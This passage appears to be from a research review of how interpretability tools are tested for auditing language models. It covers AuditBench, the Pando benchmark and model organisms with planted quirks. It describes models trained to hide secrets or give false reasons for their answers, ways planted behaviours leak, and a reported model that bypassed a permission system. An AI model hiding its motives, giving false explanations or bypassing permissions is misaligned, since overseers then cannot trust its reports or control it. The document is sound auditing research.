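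Recent studies with people mostly can't show whether agents are good substitutes for them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), for example, presents an interface for explaining how a language model works, but its user study relied on subjective ratings and short sessions. The field still lacks a test in which people and agents use the same tools on the same defective models. If the tools rank in the same order for both groups, even with different absolute success rates, developers could use agents for most comparisons and human auditors for occasional checks.

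AuditBench makes such a test more practical than it was for Marks and colleagues, because someone who has learned what is wrong with one model can still audit another with a different behaviour. Suppose 30 people each spent two hours on each of eight models, using a tool on four and only chat on the rest. This would give 120 audits with the tool and 120 without, about enough to detect a rise in success from 40% to 60%, and would take 480 hours. The specialists in Taylor and colleagues' game had half that much time for only five models. People would get better at guessing as they learned what planted behaviours tend to look like, so the researchers would have to vary the order of tool and chat-only audits from person to person.

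## Comparing a tool with simply questioning the model

In AuditBench, the agent gained more from tools that improved its questions than from tools that read the model's activations. Many tests of white-box tools could miss this because they compare an auditor using the tool with one who has little or no help. A better result with the tool doesn't show that reading the model's internals was necessary, since a well-chosen question might have worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal what it knows, and a confounder is a second possible cause that an experiment hasn't ruled out.

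In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both helped another model guess the secrets. Prefilling, which means starting the model's reply for it with words such as "My secret is:", helped more and needs no access to the model's internals.

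Tools that describe activations in words have a related problem, because activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools on simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with a model that saw only the original text and the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this model and the better tool were both right 64% of the time. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the better tool 61%. A tool could get such questions right by recovering the country's name from the activations and using its own general knowledge, which would reveal nothing about what the model that produced the activations had learned.

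One remedy is to exclude models whose planted behaviour is too easy to guess from their output. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model read samples of each model organism's output and guess the planted behaviour. They left one group of models out of their main results because the guesses were too accurate. Persistent questioning might still have exposed the planted behaviour in some of the remaining models. Zhong and colleagues instead control how a model answers when someone asks it for a reason.

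### How Pando works

The Pando benchmark consists of 720 small language models, each with a planted rule for answering yes or no. The questions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violates a policy. Every case has ten fields. Five are numbers, such as a car's price, and five have two possible values, such as new or used.

1. The researchers pick between one and four of the ten fields at random and build a decision tree from them. This is a series of tests, such as whether the price is above some amount, that ends in a yes or a no.
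2. They train a copy of Gemma 2 2B, an open model, on 100,000 cases that follow the tree. They keep it only if it gives the right answer on more than 95% of new cases.
3. A third of the models also learn to give the true reason for each answer. Another third learn to give a false reason, which cites only fields that the rule ignores. The rest learn to answer without a reason.
4. An agent sees ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 turns this material into a written rule.
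5. GPT-4.1 applies the written rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of the model's answers that it predicts correctly.

Questioning the model counts as one of the tools. The researchers prefill the reply with the model's answer and the word "because", then let the model write ten more tokens as its reason. Agents with other tools never see these reasons.

### One rule with true, missing and false reasons

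Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about policy violations that uses three fields. On one path through the tree, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. Suppose the agent sees a case that meets all three conditions and also involves an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 and a request with a complexity of 85. The model answers yes whichever kind of training it had.

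When questioned, a model that gives its true reasons cites the low oversight, the missing logging and the high risk. The agent can copy this part of the rule from the answer, so a tool that points to the same three fields adds little.

A model not trained to give reasons usually writes nothing useful after "because", so the agent has to work from the ten answers. There are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten, so a tool that picked out the right ones could help a lot here.

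A model that gives false reasons cites the unauthorised user, the low trust score and the complex request. These are all true of the case, so the reason looks convincing. But if the next case has the same oversight, logging and risk, and an authorised, highly trusted user with a simple request, the model will still answer yes, while an agent that believed the false reason would predict no.

### The most a tool can add

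Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, given the items in brackets and the new case. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. So the tool can raise accuracy by at most the square root of I/2.

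The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the likelier answer. A tool can therefore improve the predictor's accuracy only by changing the probability of a yes, and the average gain can't be larger than the average change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the size of that change based on how much information the tool adds.

Information from a tool improves accuracy only when it changes the predictor's best guess. Suppose a predictor puts the chance of a yes at 50%, and the tool moves this to 40% or 60%, equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool has added about 0.020 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the limit on the gain is √0.010, or 10 percentage points, almost exactly the actual gain. But if the predictor starts at 90% and the tool moves it to 80% or 100%, equally often, the best guess is yes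 either way, so accuracy doesn't improve even though the limit is now 19 points.

When the reasons a model gives are true and already determine its answer, I is zero and no tool can improve on them. False reasons can still help a perfect reasoner who knows that they never include the right fields. That reasoner could rule out the three fields given, which would leave 35 possible sets of three instead of 120.

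Real agents don't reason perfectly, so a tool can help them by more than this limit. It may help an agent notice something that the ten answers already imply.

### Results from 720 models

The table shows the percentage of answers that the agents predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten answers | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
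|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

RelP and the plain gradient are gradient-based attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the answer. Circuit tracing produces a graph of how internal features influence one another and the output.

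When the model gave true reasons, questioning it did at least as well as any tool. Its lead over RelP is small enough to be chance, but the test probably understates what questioning can do, because ten tokens are too few to tell the agent a reason that involves three or four fields.

When the reasons were missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised the score roughly 3 to 5 points above the score without a tool. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference. False reasons misled the agent that read them. It mentioned fields from those reasons in its written rules at a rate of 21.8%, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

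The agents with tools couldn't be misled in this way, because they never saw the model's reasons. A real auditor would have both the reasons and the tool's output, and wouldn't know whether to believe the reasons. There is some evidence that a tool helps in that situation. An agent that combined RelP with the model's reasons got 79.5% on the models with false reasons, slightly more than an agent with RelP alone.

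A much simpler program, with no access to the model's internals, scored 78.5% on the models with false reasons, almost the same as RelP, and 77.1% on those without reasons. It generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten answers, and takes a majority vote among the rest. It has the big advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree, which an auditor wouldn't know. Still, its score shows that the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so some of RelP's gain may come from compensating for that shortfall.

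RelP helped the agent identify the right fields more than it improved the agent's accuracy. For rules with four fields and no reasons, 81% of the fields the agent named were correct with RelP, compared with 50% without a tool. The agent's accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, because it also needed to know the fields it had missed and the exact cut-off values.

### Fields that are present and fields that decide

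The plain gradient method applies the idea behind gradient saliency maps to text. It starts from the difference Δ between the model's scores for yes and no, and gives each field a score

s(field) = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂e‖

where the sum runs over the field's tokens and e is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. RelP uses different rules to trace the answer back through the network.

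Zhong and colleagues show what the tools produced for a model that recommends any used car, given a used white BMW from 2016. RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed by its price (6.82) and year (4.80). In the later layers, the logit lens mostly showed the word "yes", which the agent already knew was the answer. One version of the sparse autoencoder listed features for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. Some of its labels mentioned condition, but the agent had no way to tell that condition mattered and the BMW brand did not.

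They think most tools show what is present in the input, not what decides the answer. To test this, they used each tool's output for 80 car models to score every field that has two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was scored, and how much more depended on whether the field was in the planted rule.

| Tool | Which field it is | Whether it is in the rule |
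|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 33% | Under 1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The logit lens scores some fields higher than others in nearly every model, whatever the rule. The last row is harder to interpret. The version in that row selects features by their effect on the answer, so it should be sensitive to the rule, but its labels almost never mention any of the fields. The problem could therefore be in the labels rather than the features.

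Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in behaviours that nobody had planted. Descriptions from natural-language autoencoders usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they included the connection between the two in only 0.6% of cases where editing the prompt changed the behaviour. Activations may not contain this connection in a readable form, or current tools may be unable to extract it.

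### How far the results apply

Gemma 2 2B is tiny by current standards, and few real defects can be written as a short checklist over ten named fields. A real defect may depend on something the input never mentions directly. Limiting the auditor to ten random cases is also odd, because getting another answer from a small model takes almost no compute. An auditor who could choose the cases might start with one and change a single field at a time. Eleven answers would then expose any rule that depends on one field. With thousands of answers, standard statistical methods could probably recover most of the trees without any interpretability tool. The restriction makes more sense as a stand-in for defects that appear so rarely that an auditor sees few examples.

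One of the researchers discusses two further limits in *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*. The first is that the fields line up closely with individual tokens, which suits gradient-based attribution because it scores tokens, whereas a motive that runs through a whole conversation has no single word to highlight. The second is that the researchers didn't tune the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing to the retrained models, mainly to save money but also because they worried that training a sparse autoencoder on relevant cases would leak extra answers to the agent.

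They reply that failure in an easy setting is informative. If a method can't beat questioning on clean, artificial models, it probably isn't ready for real audits. For the same reason, the researcher trusts the benchmark's negative results more than its positive ones.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules are artificial, but a weaker one to the complaint about tuning. The sparse autoencoders came from the original Gemma, before anyone had planted a rule, so they may have had no feature for it. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of selecting features and mixed ordinary text into the models' training, without much improvement. But *How to train your model organism* found that retraining 80 of the models with a different method changed how well the logit lens worked. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on these tools without adapting them, but weaker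 evidence that the methods can't work.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that researchers should show their tools beating the best existing alternative "in a fair fight". The essay describes how this went wrong for SHIFT, a method for training a model to classify people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. SHIFT works by removing internal features related to gender. Its developers compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of, but later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well.

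A fair comparison gives both sides the same information about the model. In Pando, every agent gets the same ten cases. In the account of Pando, the researcher criticises AuditBench because one of its black-box tools could generate many conversations, while the sparse autoencoder's output came from a fixed set of 50 prompts. This difference could explain part of the black-box tool's advantage.

Testing both methods on identical cases shows whether a tool extracts something from a case that the model's answer alone doesn't reveal, but it prevents a skilled questioner from choosing better questions. To find out which method an auditor should spend money on, researchers should fix the total budget and let the users of each method choose their own cases.

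That budget has to include computing. Calculating a gradient takes roughly twice as much computing as getting a one-word answer, so ten answers with gradients take about as much as thirty without. More answers would make the baseline harder to beat. On models that gave no reasons or false ones, RelP's lead over the agent without a tool was about 10 points with three cases and 4 to 5 with ten. Tools such as sparse autoencoders also take a lot of computing to train, although an auditor can spread this over many audits.

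Auditors with and without the tool should also make full use of the resources they are given. In *How to train your model organism*, the auditing agent could take 15 turns, but without a white-box tool it used an average of 3.4. If a tool improved on this agent's results, it might only be making up for the agent having stopped early.

The effort spent on prompts is the easiest thing to leave unequal, because researchers naturally spend more time on their own tool. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours improving an agent that used gradients and the model's reasons. After 78 versions, it scored 82.7% on the car models, against 80.7% for RelP. Some of the improvements had nothing to do with the model's internals, such as a short instruction to start with a simple rule, which added 0.6 points. An agent without a tool could follow the same instruction, so comparing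 the improved agent with the original baseline would overstate how much the gradients helped. Karvonen and colleagues put extra effort into the tools' prompts, including an overnight search by Claude Fable 5, and the tools still didn't help. That extra effort makes their negative result more convincing.

A search for better prompts can also pick one that scored well by chance. In Claude Code's search, the same version scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another on a small set of models. In *How to train your model organism*, five runs of RelP on a single model gave scores from 47% to 87%. Researchers should therefore give the baseline as many attempts at a good prompt as the tool gets, choose both prompts on one set of models, and compare them on another.

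## Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

A tool that beats good questioning on a benchmark may still fail in a real audit if planted defects are easier to read than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a defect by fine-tuning (further training) a finished model on a narrow set of texts that demonstrate or describe the defect. A natural defect usually arises during training on a huge variety of texts, few of which are related to it.

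### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the defect. They ran each model organism and the original model on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

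δⱼ = average of (hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, original)

where hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer. Few of the texts concern the subject of the fine-tuning, so if the training affected only that subject, δⱼ should reveal almost nothing about it.

The researchers read δⱼ in two main ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model produces. Steering adds it to the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. One model organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake-baking method. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and it answered the same request with "a cozy cat coffee".

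They then gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 model organisms had learned in fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them using the readings and five prompts of its own, but for only 39% without the readings, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. The training texts all share a subject, so the model can predict them slightly better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δⱼ with the original model's value. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

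Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. The agent's 91% therefore depends heavily on how researchers made the models, and a natural defect from broad training would probably be much harder to identify this way. The comparison also requires a copy of the model without the defect. A developer may have an earlier version, but the two versions would also differ in everything else the model learned in between.

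Some model organisms also reveal their training in what they write. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines AuditBench models built on Qwen, another open model. The documents used to train them describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The models mentioned this system or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 replies, although their instructions mentioned neither. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. About 3% of all replies were therefore of this last kind, so an auditor who read 100 replies would very likely find a description of the hidden behaviour.

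One of AuditBench's developers replied that all its core results came from Llama models, so this leak doesn't directly undermine them. But in another reply to Arcadia Alignment, independent researchers describe a tool that exploits leaks. It collects many of a model's completions and picks out those to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They report that the tool raised an auditor's average success rate on AuditBench to 73%, higher than with any other tool tested so far.

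### The same quirk planted in seven ways

If traces were equally strong in every model organism, they would inflate scores but might still rank the tools correctly. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by planting three harmless quirks in several ways: a belief in eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. The original abstract describes 54 models, and a revised version of the study has 61, all with about a billion parameters.

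They used three kinds of fine-tuning data:

- **Transcripts:** conversations that demonstrate the quirk.
- **Documents:** news articles, advertisements and other texts that mention the quirk indirectly.
- **Preferences:** pairs of replies to the same prompt, from which the model learns to favour the reply with the quirk.

Six of the methods use three kinds of training data, each both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, adds the quirk to the data for the model's original preference training, so there is no separate fine-tuning step. This is possible with OLMo 2, one of the two base models, because its developers published all its training data.

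A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, whatever tool the auditor uses, so the researchers adjusted the training until each method produced a given quirk about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

The tools' success still varied widely, and which training methods made a quirk easy to read depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. With activation oracles and steering, the integrated version was the hardest or second-hardest to read for every quirk. With the logit lens, the Italian-food quirk was an exception. Chance in training doesn't seem to explain the variation, because reordering the training data changed the scores much less than changing the training method did. However, the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk.

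Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data reliably weakened the traces, but often weakened the planted belief somewhat too. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant and found no such pattern. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times.

A cheaper method than integrated training made quirks even harder to read. The researchers had a model organism write replies, then trained a fresh model of a different type on those replies, a process called distillation. These were the average success rates of an AI investigator using an activation oracle:

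| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The distilled models showed their quirks about as often as the models they were distilled from. The drop may have occurred because the distilled models were never trained on the original fine-tuning data, whose unnatural style may be part of what the oracle detects.

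If natural defects resemble integrated ones, an oracle that succeeds 41% of the time on typical model organisms would succeed only about 11% of the time in practice. Integrated training is still an imitation, because the researchers chose the quirk and wrote or selected the data for it. They expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect.

Variation between training methods also limits what a large number of audits can show. Suppose a tool's uplift varies between methods with standard deviation σₘ, and between repeated audits with standard deviation σₐ. With M methods and n audits for each, the standard error of the average uplift is

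√(σₘ²/M + σₐ²/(Mn))

Extra audits reduce only the second term. If σₘ is 10 percentage points and a benchmark uses four methods, the standard error is at least 5 points even after thousands of audits. AuditBench has four versions of each behaviour, and the average effect of its white-box tools ranged from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 4, depending on the version. The formula also makes the optimistic assumption that the methods are a random sample of the ways real defects arise.

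### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things unrelated to the defect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace compared model organisms with their original models on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural their written reasoning looked. They measured naturalness by whether a judge could tell the two models' reasoning apart. A sample of 80 Pando models kept 85.7% of the original's score for conversation but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning.

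They also examined 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues. Among models with the same quirk, the logit lens found more quirk-related words in those that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92). This is surprising, because one might expect a model that stays closer to the original to hide its quirk better.

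General knowledge may not be the cause. The MMLU scores ranged only from 35.5% to 42.8%, and most of the correlation came from a difference between training methods. Models trained on preferences usually kept more of their knowledge than those trained on transcripts or documents, and they were easier to read with the logit lens. The correlation appeared only when the lens was applied directly to a model's activations. When it was applied to the difference from the original model, the correlation was 0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative.

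Which submarine model is easiest to read depends on the tool. The integrated version was among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, but it scored highest of five when Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the logit lens directly. Even then, the lens assigned less than 0.1% of its probability to submarine-related words, so the model was still not easy to read.

Four of the baking models show that traces and damage are separate problems. The last column gives the share of words read from δⱼ that a judge considered relevant to the quirk.

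| How researchers planted the false facts | MMLU | Conversation, out of 10 | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not planted (original model) | 38.6% | 5.34 | 0% |
| Documents alone | 38.6% | 5.24 | 22.5% |
| Documents with unrelated data | 38.5% | 5.15 | 25.2% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 37.2% | 3.85 | 0% |
| Integrated training | 39.3% | 5.59 | 0% |

The document-trained models have strong traces but little damage, while the transcript-trained one is damaged but has no trace that this method can find.

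A trace raises a tool's score by adding a clue that a natural defect would lack. This mainly helps tools that look for unusual content or compare the model with its original. Damage probably lowers the scores of tools that rely on the model working normally. The logit lens, for example, should work less well if fine-tuning has disturbed the way a middle layer represents words. Roughly,

benchmark score = score on a natural defect + effect of traces − effect of damage

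Suppose two tools would each find 30% of natural defects. If planting defects leaves traces that add 25 points to the first tool's score and causes damage that takes 10 points from the second's, the tools would score 55% and 20% on the benchmark, and a developer would wrongly drop the second.

Damage to a model can also exaggerate a tool's uplift by making auditors without the tool perform worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace show an example in which a Pando model, trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", gave no reason when asked for one. Questioning a model like this will look useless, even if it would work well on a normal chatbot.

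The damage from planting a defect has no stable relationship with audit results, so researchers can't simply measure it and correct for it. Among the clinical model organisms, those better at conversation showed less evidence of gender bias in a white-box tool's output (correlation −0.40), while those with higher medical accuracy showed more evidence of race bias (0.49). Such correlations can also mislead. Pando models with more general knowledge seemed easier to audit, even for an agent whose only access to the model was ten of its answers. This was because simple planted rules are easier to work out, and training a model to follow them also does less damage.

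A better approach is to avoid the damage in the first place. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on preferences and then moving the weights part of the way back:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

For a model with a planted age bias, the bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but became too weak at 0.6. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended in some form as a remedy for traces. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's, partly because the models copied the formatting of the added data.

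Some model organisms are designed to be harder to deal with than the real models that researchers worry about, rather than to resemble them. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes these worst-case model organisms from natural ones and gives AuditBench as a worst-case example. A method that works in the worst case should also work in easier ones, but only if the model organism is harder in every way that affects the method. Training against confession makes AuditBench's models harder to question, so they could be a worst case for an interviewer. But the narrow training that planted their behaviours may make them fairly easy to interpret with a white-box tool.

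### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

The alternative is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted, but then researchers need another way to know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues get it by asking what would happen if someone edited the prompt, since they can make the edit and see. Their test works as follows:

1. They give an open model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each. An AI screener picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses.
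2. An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes and collects 30 new responses for each edit. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
3. The researchers turn up to four of these edits into claims that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard edits in between, so that chance seldom decides the answer.
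4. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also use an interpretability tool up to five times.

One example is Gemma's mistake about the range of the function randomNum. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" cut the error rate by 83 percentage points, so the claim that renaming matters is true. When the agent instead removed all the code around the function, the error rate rose slightly, from 87% to 93%, so a claim that the surrounding code matters would be false. Both claims sound reasonable beforehand, and the predictor has to tell which is true without seeing the results.

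Karvonen and colleagues score the predictions with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one:

AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false)

where s is the probability that the predictor gives a claim. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

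On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the predictor achieved an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. Adding activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve this. The researchers varied how often the predictor could use each tool and how many tokens it could examine at a time. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Small gains are still possible, but an auditor would hardly notice them.

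The result was similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with natural-language autoencoders and to 0.746 with sparse autoencoders.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did sometimes use the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

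In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It lowered the probability it gave the claim from 56% to 32%, but the claim was true.

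Overall, natural-language autoencoders made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

A likely reason is that the descriptions stated the link between cause and behaviour for only 0.6% of true claims. Choosing better tokens wouldn't have helped much, because the share rose only to 1.2% when the researchers searched the descriptions of every token. Vaguer hints were common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the conversation.

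Planted defects often require much less of a tool. With a Taboo model, an auditor can spot the secret word by checking which concepts are active just as the model starts its reply and picking out any that don't appear in the prompt. The names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know whether they matter.

I think this difference in the question may matter more than whether the defect was planted. Pando's rules are planted, but they depend on fields the auditor can already see, and there too the logit lens and sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference. Karvonen and colleagues' test differs from most auditing games in both the origin of the behaviour and the type of question. Researchers could separate the two by having a predictor judge prompt edits for models with planted quirks. If the tools still didn't help, the type of question would be the more likely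 reason.

### How much the negative result shows

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's activations but not change them or edit the prompt. This rule is necessary because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment and get the right answer. But it excludes steering, whereas a real auditor could use a tool's output to choose an experiment and then run it. Under the rule, nobody knows the highest possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

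All three tools read activations, but the information about what causes a behaviour may lie in the weights or become visible only when someone traces the computation. This test left out the gradient-based methods that helped in Pando. They would be an obvious addition, although a gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input, which is close to the kind of experiment the rule forbids.

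The biggest limitation is that anyone with access to the model could check these causes by editing the prompt, whereas auditors most need tools when no prompt edit would isolate the cause. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on simple, checkable causes is a bad sign for harder ones. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since they accept in their summary that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations inside the model and so suit these tools better.

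The test also leaves out rare behaviour. A claim counts as true only if there is a change of at least 50 points, so the behaviour has to be common before or after the edit. A company worried about something its model does once in ten thousand conversations learns little from this result. A tool that could flag those conversations would be valuable even if it couldn't explain them.

Researchers could partly avoid relying on planted defects by testing tools on natural ones that developers have already found and fixed. They would give auditors the version of the model from before the fix, without saying what was wrong with it, and see whether a tool helped them find the defect. The researchers would know the correct answer without having planted the defect. However, the sample would be biased towards defects that existing methods can find, so the results would be weak evidence of a tool's ability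 to find others. The auditing agents would also have to be models whose training data ended before the developer announced the defect.

Companies already use these tools to audit new models. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, have claimed, for example, that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass was wrong, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could have concluded by reading the conversation. That comparison needs no planted defect, and a company could include it in its next audit by having a second auditor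 write down an explanation before seeing the tool's output.

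## When a model's internals have no human description

Every test so far has an answer someone could write down, such as a hidden motive or the effect of renaming a parameter. An auditor can give that answer only if she can put what the tool shows her into words. Sometimes she can't, because the model uses a concept that people don't have. Sometimes the concepts are familiar, but the model spreads the computation over so many parts that no short description fits. And sometimes the activation contains something she could describe, but the tool doesn't capture it.

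These problems need different remedies. People can sometimes learn a new concept, and developers can improve a tool that misses things, but a computation with no short description may leave an auditor with only the model's behaviour as evidence. All three problems look alike to the auditor, who sees a vague label, a wrong label or nothing.

### Concepts that people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong to both, some only to people and some only to machines. Their example of a machine-only concept comes from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and the program went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that AlphaGo had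 recognised a general pattern that no human player had thought of and that people still don't understand.

This is suggestive at best, because AlphaGo also searched through many possible continuations and could have found a strange move without a general concept behind it. In an experiment on the chess program AlphaZero, four grandmasters learned unfamiliar concepts taken from the program, which is better evidence. The result also shows that people can sometimes acquire a concept they lack.

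A familiar word can hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call its concept sentimentₘ, with an m for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

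Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a clear case of a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They trained only the numbers that represent this word, until asking for an answer described by the new word produced a single sentence. When they then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

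When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. An auditor who saw "lack" as a feature label would probably think it meant something missing, not "brief".

Brevity is an ordinary concept, though, so the example doesn't show that Gemma has concepts people can't grasp. A model's failure to describe a concept doesn't show this either. The researchers trained seven new words and had Gemma describe each one, then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the long descriptions produced 83%. The largest gap was for a word that made Gemma use "like" very often. The word produced the full effect and Gemma's description produced only 32% of it,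 although a person could have described the habit in a few words.

The obvious objection to the vocabulary argument is that people can describe a new concept by combining old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mostly accept this, but they reply that long descriptions are clumsy and that people can't easily combine them into new ideas. For example, it would be hard to talk about buildings without the word "house". Their claim is therefore weaker than their title suggests, but it still matters for auditing, because an auditor who needs a page of text for each concept won't get through many of them.

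### Computations with no short description

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry less about single missing concepts than about messy differences between human and machine thinking. They think language models might do some of their thinking in ways "that may not have short explanations".

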